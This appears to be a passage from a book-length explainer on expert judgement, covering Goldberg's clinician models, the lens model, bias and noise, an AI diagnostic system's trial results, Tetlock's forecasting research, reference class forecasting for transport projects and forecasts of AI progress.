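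Hillel Einhorn had expert doctors record features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rate how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival when Einhorn put them into a regression, which suggests that the doctors had identified relevant information and then combined it poorly.

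### Goldberg's models of clinicians

A fitted formula has one unfair advantage, because it is derived from the correct answers to past cases. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, removed this advantage by fitting formulas only to a clinician's judgements.

The data came from 861 psychiatric patients at seven American hospitals and clinics. Each had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis, which involves losing touch with reality, or neurosis, a less severe disorder. Each had also taken a long personality questionnaire scored on 11 scales. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to use the 11 scores to rate every patient from least to most likely to be psychotic.

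Goldberg then proceeded as follows:

1. He took one clinician's ratings and ran a regression to find the 11 weights that best reproduced them. The true diagnoses played no part in this step.
2. He used those weights to calculate a new rating for every patient. This was the model of the clinician.
3. He compared the clinician's ratings and the model's ratings with the true diagnoses.
4. He repeated this for the other 28 clinicians.

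Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. The average clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's correlated 0.31. To check that this advantage didn't come from testing the models on the same patients used to build them, Goldberg also built them on a seventh of the cases and tested them on the rest. The models were still more accurate than the clinicians 79% of the time.

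Clinicians believed that the meaning of a high score on one scale depended on the pattern of the other scores. A weighted sum ignores such patterns, so it should have failed at this kind of task.

Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness or distraction changes how a clinician rates the same set of scores, and these changes can't make the ratings more accurate. A formula keeps the clinician's general policy but gives the same scores the same rating every time.

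The improvement from 0.28 to 0.31 is small, and other methods did better. The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings scored 0.35, but this required every clinician to judge every patient. A model of that average scored slightly lower, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the scatter. A simple formula based on real diagnoses, which added three of the scales and subtracted two others, scored 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best clinician. Modelling an expert is therefore most useful when nobody has recorded the outcomes, which is the situation Goldberg had in mind.

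### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgement as looking at the world through a lens. A judge can't see the outcome directly, only cues that are more or less closely connected with it. In an early application of this idea in 1955, Kenneth Hammond had 10 clinical psychologists estimate the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots (Brunswik Society, 2025). The median correlation between the psychologists' estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

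Hammond and others later worked out how to divide such a correlation into parts. The method fits one weighted sum of the cues to the outcomes and another to the judge's ratings, then compares the two. It uses four numbers, shown here with Goldberg's averages.

| | What it measures | Goldberg's clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Re | Predictability: how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome | 0.46 |
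| Rs | Consistency: how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's ratings | 0.77 |
| G | Matching: the correlation between those two weighted sums | 0.68 |
| C | The correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | 0.08 |

The judge's accuracy is then

G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²).

With Goldberg's figures, the first part is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the second is about 0.05. The total is 0.29, close to the 0.28 he observed. The small gap comes from using averages.

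Replacing a clinician with a model sets Rs to 1, which raises the first part to 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31, and removes the second. The clinicians therefore gained about 0.05 in accuracy by reading patterns that a weighted sum misses, but lost 0.07 through inconsistency.

Rs is an imperfect measure of consistency. A clinician who applied a complicated rule identically every time would also have a low Rs, because a weighted sum couldn't reproduce the rule. The models' success shows that most of what they discarded was useless, but some of it may have been a bad rule that the clinician followed consistently. To distinguish a bad rule from inconsistency, a researcher has to give people the same case twice.

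Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) combined five decades of lens-model studies, covering 259 tasks and nearly 320,000 judgements. (The 2008 journal version covers 249 tasks.) The judges' consistency averaged 0.80 and their accuracy 0.55, which is fairly high. Models of the judges would have scored 0.64 for accuracy. Goldberg's result was therefore typical, though the average gain from modelling was larger than his.

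Their analysis also supports Dawes's idea that people's strength is in finding the cues. On tasks with more than three cues, people who had to work out the cues for themselves had an average accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for people who were given them. The people who found their own cues were less consistent, but some of them were probably using information that the researchers hadn't recorded.

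Other results are harder to fit with the previous section's account of skill. Experts were more consistent than novices once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks, but they were no more accurate. Being told how the cues related to the outcome seemed to help people improve, but learning only the outcome after each judgement did not. This suggests that people learn slowly from outcomes that depend partly on chance. It doesn't refute Kahneman and Klein, who were thinking of years of practice, whereas these learning experiments averaged 103 trials.

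### Bias and noise in one equation

The lens model uses correlations, which show whether someone ranks cases well but not whether all their numbers are too high. A second equation covers both problems. Take the average of the squared errors in a set of judgements. Then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. To see why, write each error as the bias plus a deviation, *d*. Its square is bias² + 2 × bias × *d* + *d*². The deviations average zero, so the middle term disappears when you average over all the judgements, and what is left is bias² plus noise².

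Suppose valuers price houses $10,000 too high on average (the bias), with noise of $20,000.

| | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valuer | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Average of four independent valuers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| One valuer, with the bias removed | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Averaging four independent judgements divides noise² by four and leaves the bias unchanged. In this example, averaging reduces the error far more than removing the bias would. If the bias were 20 and the noise 10 instead, one valuer's error would still be 500, but averaging four judgements would reduce it only to 425, while removing the bias would reduce it to 100. The equation doesn't show whether bias or noise is usually the bigger problem, so both have to be measured.

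Averaging reduces noise less when the valuers are not independent. Valuers who have talked to each other, or who all trained at the same firm, will tend to deviate in the same direction. If the correlation between any two valuers' deviations is 0.5, averaging four valuations reduces noise² only from 400 to 250, for a total error of 350.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued that organisations pay too little attention to noise, partly because nobody can see it in a single judgement. They divided noise into three kinds.

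| | Burglar | Forger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| Judge B | 8 years | 6 years | 7 years |

Judge B's sentences are two years longer than Judge A's on average. Such differences between people's averages are **level noise**. B gives the burglar four more years than A does but gives the forger the same sentence as A does, so the two judges also disagree about which crime is worse. That disagreement is **pattern noise**. If Judge A would have given the same burglar five years on a different day, that difference is **occasion noise**. The squares of the three add up to the square of the total noise.

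The book applies this to a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the defendants in 16 invented cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. Total noise was 3.4 years. Level noise was 2.4 years, and the remainder was also 2.4 years, because the components add as squares (2.4² + 2.4² ≈ 3.4²). The remainder mixes pattern noise with occasion noise because each judge sentenced each case only once.

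In a **noise audit**, an organisation runs its own version of this study. Several people judge the same realistic cases without consulting each other, and the organisation measures how much their judgements differ. Nobody needs to know the right answers, so an organisation can measure noise even where it can't measure bias.

Kahneman and his co-authors described an audit at an insurance company. Executives wrote the cases, and underwriters, who set the price of a policy, each named a premium. When two underwriters priced the same case, the median difference between their premiums was 55% of the pair's average. Premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by that much. For the staff who estimate the cost of claims, the median was 43%. The executives had expected about 10%.

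An insurer loses customers when a premium is too high and loses money on the policy when it is too low, so its pricing errors don't cancel out even if its premiums are right on average.

### Criticisms of the noise argument

The evidence from the insurer is hard to check because the company is anonymous and the book doesn't include the data. The underwriters also worked on paper exercises and couldn't ask for missing information or talk to a colleague.

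A deeper criticism is that disagreement isn't always error. Two different premiums for the same policy can't both be the best price, so "noise" fits the insurer well. In sentencing, however, two judges who disagree about whether burglary is worse than forgery may have different values, and no later event will prove either of them wrong. There is still a strong fairness objection to making a defendant's sentence depend on which judge is free that morning, but the error equation doesn't support it, because the equation requires a true value.

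Whether an error counts as noise or bias also depends on whether one considers a single judge or the whole court system. A judge who always adds two years to sentences is biased, but across the system those two years are part of the level noise. Getting rid of noise can therefore mean correcting many individual biases, so the book departs less from the older research than its title suggests.

Finally, reducing noise can make the remaining bias more damaging. Suppose the valuers all switch to a formula with a bias of 15 and no noise. Their mean squared error falls from 500 to 225. But if the bias comes from overpricing one neighbourhood, every buyer there now pays too much, and trying a different valuer won't help. Mean squared error doesn't reflect who bears the errors. This is a reason to check a formula before everyone uses it, but not to prefer noise, since a formula's bias is at least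 easy to find and correct.

### Whether careful thinking can be noisy

System 1 seems to produce some noise, but it may not be the only source, and System 2 may not be the cure. Anchoring, for example, can cause either noise or bias. If everybody in the wheel-of-fortune experiment had spun their own wheel, the different anchors would have scattered their answers and produced noise, whereas showing them all the same number would have produced bias.

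But deliberation can be noisy too. In an experiment that Brunswik published in 1956, some people estimated an object's size by eye and others calculated it from measurements. The estimates by eye were rarely exact but clustered around the truth. Nearly half of the calculated answers were exactly right, but some of the others were enormously wrong, because a mistake at any step of a calculation can produce a large error.

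Professionals also reach different answers when they repeat a task that clearly needs thought. Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen (2007) had seven software professionals estimate how many hours programming tasks would take, and repeated some of the tasks weeks later without telling them. The two estimates for a task differed by 71% on average.

Evans and Stanovich's definition of System 2 doesn't imply consistency. Using working memory doesn't determine which facts a person thinks of first or how much weight they give each one, so two careful people can weigh the same facts differently. A person who follows a written scoring rule will be more consistent, but that is because of the rule. Noise is therefore hard to fit into the two-system account. The findings about noise hardly depend on that account, and Goldberg's comparison would have the same result however many kinds of thinking there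 were.

### Where experts have the advantage

Meehl himself described the best reason for overruling a formula, which is knowing a decisive fact too rare for anyone to have included. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

People find too many broken-leg exceptions. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert overrides it in 10 of them. If those 10 are ordinary cases, the formula was right in about 8, so the expert makes about 8 right answers wrong and corrects only about 2. Overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks. A real broken leg easily meets that condition, but an impression that a candidate is special probably doesn't. Many people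 are also reluctant to use a formula's advice at all.

Changing conditions are another reason to keep experts involved, because a formula assumes that its cues still mean what they used to. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from Google searches, worked well at first. But by early 2013 it was predicting more than twice the actual number of flu-related visits to doctors, as David Lazer and colleagues reported in 2014. Someone has to notice when that happens, but that person should not necessarily go back to making the predictions. A very simple projection from official flu figures a few weeks old did better than Google's system.

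A formula also needs a measurable outcome to predict, and that outcome may be the wrong one. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a formula American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the sickest people but had it predict future medical costs, which are easier to record. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients who qualified for extra help from about 18% to 47%. The designers had replaced a hard question with an easier one, as people do when they judge that Steve is a librarian.

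Dawes accepted that some outcomes can't practically be measured. An admissions committee would like to know who will have a fulfilling career, but nobody can define that precisely, and the committee would have to wait at least 20 years to find out. He still recommended a formula that gives equal weight to the qualities everyone agrees are relevant. That seems sensible for choosing among 500 applicants, but no one can test whether it works, so the case for it rests on how well similar formulas have done elsewhere.

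One published study seemed to show experts beating models of themselves. Robert Libby had 43 bank loan officers predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios that the officers had asked for. On average, the officers predicted correctly for 74% of the firms and their models for 72%. Goldberg later noticed that some of the ratios had a few extreme values, which distort a weighted sum. When he rescaled the ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models beat their officers. The original result had depended on how a person prepared the numbers, a step that Meehl's formulas left to people.

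### An AI system that chooses its own questions

Modern AI systems do some of that preparatory work. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (22 October 2026), Microsoft AI announced a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. Its several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, argue over them and choose the next question or test, taking account of each test's cost.

The hardest part of the trial used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusual cases for doctors to learn from. The AI or the physician starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. Another AI model has the full case and reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't include, the model makes up a plausible result.

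| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83% | 36% with textbooks and internet search; 22% without |
| Cases from emergency admissions | 80% | 47% |

In the contests that Meehl reviewed, the expert and the formula received the same facts and were compared only on how well they combined them. In this contest, both sides also had to decide what to find out, which Dawes thought only people could do. The AI did much better at the whole task.

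The study doesn't show how much of the gap comes from inconsistency. Reference materials raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points, so a good part of the gap probably came from differences in medical knowledge. Unlike Goldberg's fixed formula, MAI-DxO uses language models, which can give different answers to the same case. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often that happens.

International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) pointed out that the researchers used simulations rather than real consultations. Doctors had already examined the patients, decided which complaints were worth recording and written down the results. Every published case also has a diagnosis worth publishing, whereas most people who see a family doctor about a headache have nothing rare. A system that is good at finding rare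 diseases could harm those patients by looking for them too often. The emergency cases reduce this worry somewhat, because they were more typical and the AI kept most of its lead.

The comparison also depends on which physicians were chosen. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relayed an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were generalists, whereas in a real hospital specialists or a whole team would handle cases this hard. A score of 36% for one generalist is therefore a poor guide to how a hospital would perform. It is a better guide to places where patients have access only to a generalist.

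A separate study from earlier in 2026 used records from a real emergency room. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). This smaller gap is probably closer to what one should expect on everyday cases, though the two studies used different AI systems and standards. The AI again had only text. The researchers stressed that clinicians must also deal with images, sounds and nonverbal cues, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

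Microsoft has begun studying MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in its emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital.

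## Why forecasts go wrong

Unlike a diagnosis, a forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet, and a single outcome rarely proves a forecaster right or wrong. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance may have judged the odds correctly even if it doesn't happen. To measure forecasters' skill, researchers have to score many of their forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the **Brier score**, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

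Suppose a forecaster says 90% for events that happen 70% of the time. The average squared error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% also gets 0.25. Saying 70% would have reduced the error to 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21.

More generally, if events happen with frequency *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

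The first part is the penalty for poor calibration, here 0.2², or 0.04. The second part, here 0.21, comes from the uncertainty of the events, and even someone who knows the true frequency can't avoid it. The expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

Good forecasters also need **discrimination**, which means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, 24 of which are rainy, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which are rainy. Both are equally well calibrated, but the second has a Brier score of 0.15 and the first 0.21, where lower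 is better.

A Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus ran a contest on AI questions in 2018 and 2019, and that its community averaged 0.146 on the questions that had resolved. That beats always forecasting 50%, but it doesn't show that these forecasters were better than people who scored 0.2 on harder questions.

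### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) report in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* that he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and that he had 82,361 forecasts by 2003. The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience.

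Most questions offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between, and the expert rated how likely each was. Dan Gardner and Tetlock put the total at about 28,000 predictions in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), presumably because they counted each set of three ratings as one prediction.

Accuracy varied with forecasters' style of thinking, but not clearly with their qualifications, years of experience or access to secret information. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms for two groups of forecasters. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything, while "foxes" drew on many ideas and were readier to doubt themselves. When they explained a forecast, hedgehogs tended to say "moreover" and foxes "however".

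The blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports the results as a combined accuracy score, on which the average expert gets 0 and higher scores are better.

| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Statistical models fitted to past data | 0.07 |
| Cautious extrapolation of the trend in each case | 0.035 |
| Aggressive extrapolation of the trend in each case | 0.025 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Average expert | 0 |
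| Equal chances for all three outcomes | −0.01 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Recent base rates (two versions) | −0.025 and −0.045 |

The statistical models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, while even the best human forecasters struggled to explain more than 20%. But some simple rules did not beat the experts. Those that just repeated recent base rates did worse than giving every outcome an equal chance.

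Tetlock found that the average expert forecast slightly better than chance, and that the foxes did better still. People often summarise the book, wrongly, as proof that experts forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. That comparison also makes random guessing look better than it is. Bryan Caplan, an economist writing on Econlib (2007), pointed out that Tetlock avoided easy questions, on which experts would have comfortably beaten random guessing, and divided the answers into sensible categories, which ruled out absurd guesses such as the economy growing by a million per cent.

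When Tetlock gave a similar task to psychology undergraduates at Berkeley, they did far worse than both the experts and chance. Knowing something about politics therefore does help, but the benefit levels off early, since the experts barely beat well-informed people from outside the field. The experts also did worse than trend extrapolation, which takes almost no effort and is a more useful benchmark than chance.

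The experts may have done poorly because they were answering a long survey with nothing at stake. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, suspects that they gave many answers without much thought. If so, some of their errors came from not deliberating, though it is odd that people who had spent a decade on a subject didn't have better quick answers about it.

### Overconfidence

Overconfident forecasters state probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. In Tetlock's data, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" didn't, according to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Gardner. Someone who says 100% for events that happen 73% of the time gets a Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than always saying 50%.

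Some forecasting errors begin in intuition, because a coherent story feels convincing whether or not it predicts anything, as Kahneman found when he assessed army candidates. Deliberation can make these errors worse. Tetlock found that experts almost always worked out the odds assuming their own view of the world was correct. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure of her theory of a government's politics. She gives the government a 90% chance of surviving if the theory is right and 40% if it is wrong, so her forecast should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. If she forgets that the theory could be wrong, she will say 90%, however carefully she reasons from it.

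Hedgehogs were also slow to change their minds. When an outcome surprised them, they moved their beliefs by only 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, compared with 59% for foxes. On some questions, hedgehogs moved their beliefs in the wrong direction.

Incentives add to the problem. Better-known experts tended to make less accurate forecasts, although the correlation was mild. Tetlock thought that television prefers confident people with a single message, since a debate between two foxes soon fills up with qualifications. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), he and Gardner explained that a famous columnist would avoid a fair contest because the columnist would probably do about as well as the readers, and so lose standing even with a respectable score.

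People who use forecasts don't always insist on accuracy. During the Second World War the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a young statistician, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless. His superiors told him that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

### The inside view

Kahneman once joined a team of teachers and academics writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells how the members each wrote down how long the work would take. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long similar teams had taken from the same stage.

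The expert realised that about 40% of similar teams had never finished. As far as he could recall, the others had taken seven to ten years, and he judged the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. Schools rarely used the result.

The first estimates came from the **inside view**, a forecast based on the details of the case at hand. The expert's second answer came from the **outside view**, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. The **planning fallacy** is people's tendency to underestimate the time, cost and risk of their own plans.

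The expert already knew about the other teams when he wrote down his first estimate, but he didn't think of them. That is a failure of intuition, much like neglecting the base rate for librarians and farmers. The estimate itself took deliberation, since the members had to imagine the steps ahead and add up the time. Thinking harder about those steps would probably not have helped, because projects are often delayed by something nobody thought to list. It is less clear why the team ignored the figures after hearing them. Perhaps its members had already put in too much work to want to stop.

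Sometimes a reminder is enough to improve a forecast. New college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers, which can't be true of a whole group. Another group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores. Their expectations were about 20% lower, but still too optimistic.

### Scenarios

A detailed scenario can seem likelier than one of its own parts, as in the Linda problem. Tetlock tested what happens when experts think through many scenarios. Around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, he asked some of them how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 1, as they should. He then split the outcomes into more specific stories, involving separatist election wins, economic downturns and different degrees of bitterness. The probabilities then added up to 1.58 on average, and to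 2.09 for foxes.

Someone who imagines five routes to different outcomes and gives each a 30% chance has assigned 150% in total. Intuition makes each story feel plausible, but people have to deliberate to produce the stories. Foxes did worst because they took more of the stories seriously. Even after they adjusted their numbers to add up to 100%, their forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'. This is a warning for organisations that run scenario exercises to make people more open-minded, because the exercise did the most harm to forecasters who were already open-minded.

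### Hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think they saw it coming, which is called **hindsight bias**. Many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving a higher probability to what happened than they had, though foxes did this less.

The experts also excused their failed forecasts by saying that the event had nearly happened, that it would still happen, or that they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the safe side. Hardly any of them extended the first excuse to rivals whose predictions had nearly failed. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these defences, and the hedgehogs still scored worse.

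Misremembering a forecast seems to come mostly from intuition, since people don't choose to misremember. Making excuses for a wrong forecast takes deliberation, and experts with a reputation to protect have good reason to look for them. Both damage learning. An expert who misremembers a forecast gets no useful feedback even when the outcome is clear. A written record corrects the false memory, but it doesn't prevent excuses.

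### Forecasting from a reference class

The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for estimating what big projects will cost:

1. Find a group of similar finished projects, called the reference class.
2. Work out how far each one went over its estimated cost, and put the overruns in order.
3. Choose an acceptable risk of going over budget, and add the matching percentage to the new estimate.

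The British government adopted the method for large transport projects, using Flyvbjerg's data. Half of the rail projects in the class had gone over their estimates by no more than 40%, and four-fifths by no more than 57%. These percentages are called uplifts.

The first recorded use of reference class forecasting, in October 2004, was for a planned second tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup calculated that the project would need a budget of £357 million (the base cost plus 40%) for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million (the base cost plus 57%) for an 80% chance.

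The tram project went 52% over its estimate after inflation (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018, *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*). That falls between the two uplifts, so the more cautious one would roughly have covered it. This is only a rough test because the 52% is for the whole project rather than the second line. Still, the cautious uplift did better than the project team's analysis, which put the chance of staying within the available funding at more than 95%.

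### Which class, and whose mistake

The answer depends on which projects go into the class. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) expanded the rail class from 46 projects to 355 and also listed the 18 British ones separately. Applying each set of figures to the Edinburgh line's £255 million gives these budgets:

| Reference class | Even chance of staying within budget | 80% chance |
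|---|---|---|
| 46 rail projects (2004) | £357 million | £400 million |
| 355 rail projects (2020) | £303 million | £408 million |
| 18 British rail projects (2020) | £286 million | £428 million |

The promoters' £320 million was more likely than not to be too low by the 2004 figures, but had a slightly better than even chance of being enough by the 2020 figures. It was too low for 80% certainty under all three classes.

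A broad reference class includes projects that aren't much like the new one, while a narrow class may have too few projects to be reliable. No statistical rule fully settles which class to use, so forecasters still have to use judgement. Some projects, such as a fusion power plant, have no finished examples to compare with. Even so, *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that most studies comparing the method with conventional estimates favoured it.

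Optimism is a less certain explanation for the cost overruns. Flyvbjerg argued that honest technical errors should average out near zero and shrink as methods improve, whereas rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average and accuracy had not improved in 70 years. That pattern fits optimism, but it also fits **strategic misrepresentation**, in which planners deliberately understate costs to win approval. Cities compete for national funds, so a city that gives an honest estimate may lose to one that understates its costs. Other researchers blame complexity and ordinary error. Even unbiased estimates could produce overruns if funders tend to approve the projects that look cheapest, because those will often be the ones whose costs were underestimated by chance.

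The explanation matters because a planner who is lying isn't making a mistake that a better method would correct. Flyvbjerg thought reference classes would achieve little in such cases without penalties for misleading forecasts. Kahneman was more hopeful, provided that an independent body did the check. Planners who expect someone to raise their base estimate later could still defeat the method by lowering it first.

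Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared British projects before and after the government made the method compulsory and found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5%. This is encouraging, but a bigger budget reduces the overrun even if the project costs as much as before. More accurate cost estimates also don't always lead to better choices. A study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones, with no overall economic gain.

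### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how participants worked through four stages and had to give reasons for their numerical forecasts.

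Some questions asked how AI would do on standard tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts. Another question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

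| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single result with a 9% chance wouldn't prove the forecasts were wrong, but all four results were higher than expected. The same general improvement in language models drove all four, so they aren't independent mistakes.

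The institute concluded that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. Across all 38 resolved questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". This is close to what Tetlock found 20 years earlier. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the long-term risk of catastrophe, so the results don't show whose warnings or reassurances to believe.

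Forecasters also underestimated AI progress in earlier contests. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of several AI tests, and the result on the MATH benchmark landed in the far upper tail of those forecasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters were too low again in the follow-up contest, and that experts underestimated progress even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), however, ranks professional superforecasters last and puts Steinhardt's own predictions and the Metaculus community's among the best. It therefore remains unclear which group forecasts AI better.

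### Why the AI forecasts were too low

Most of the errors described so far would lead forecasters to predict too much change rather than too little. The planning fallacy makes people expect progress too soon, and detailed scenarios make dramatic events seem likelier. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's hedgehogs also predicted too much change. Overconfidence can explain why the forecasters' ranges were too narrow, but not why the results were repeatedly above them.

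*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants in the 2022 tournament typically spent dozens of hours on it, debated in groups and could win prizes for accuracy. Any errors they made therefore happened mainly while they were deliberating, and haste and indifference don't explain them either.

The errors most likely came from taking an outside view with the wrong reference class. Forecasters who start from how often things change usually do well, and the "nothing will change" rule was hard to beat in this tournament. But ordinary technologies, or AI's own slower years, would have been a poor guide to what happened after 2022. This would also explain why superforecasters were further off than experts, if superforecasters rely more on such records. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of errors, and the institute's results don't test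 it directly.

On the climate questions, the same participants expected too much of green technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts were also further off on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore come partly from general optimism about technology, as well as from knowledge of the field.

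Forecasters can follow trends instead, but trends can break. The survey paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) argued that experts could use the fairly regular improvement in AI performance in areas such as game-playing and computer vision, even though nobody can predict single breakthroughs. On one test, however, OpenAI's models went only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and many people took this to mean that real progress was years away.

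The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

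## What makes some forecasters more accurate

The word "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five university teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to political and economic events. According to Paul Schoemaker and Tetlock's article *Superforecasting*, more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions.

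Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the five teams, the Good Judgment Project, which had the best forecasts in both of the first two years. Tetlock's earlier study had shown that some experts forecast better than others. The Good Judgment team could also test what makes people better at forecasting, because it randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training and teamwork.

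### Training and teams

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reported on the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their forecasts as often as they liked. All the volunteers had a degree and had completed about two hours of tests. They received a fixed payment, but leader boards showed who was doing best.

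Some volunteers took a 45-minute course in probability. It taught them to:

- start from a reference class, as in the outside view
- average estimates from several sources, such as polls, models and expert panels
- project trends forward when the question was about a quantity
- watch for overconfidence, neglect of base rates, and the habit of looking only for evidence that supports one's own view.

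Others took a course on imagining scenarios, which helped, though less than the probability course. Thinking through scenarios had made Tetlock's experts worse at forecasting, but this course also warned people against predicting too much change and against the experts' mistake of giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

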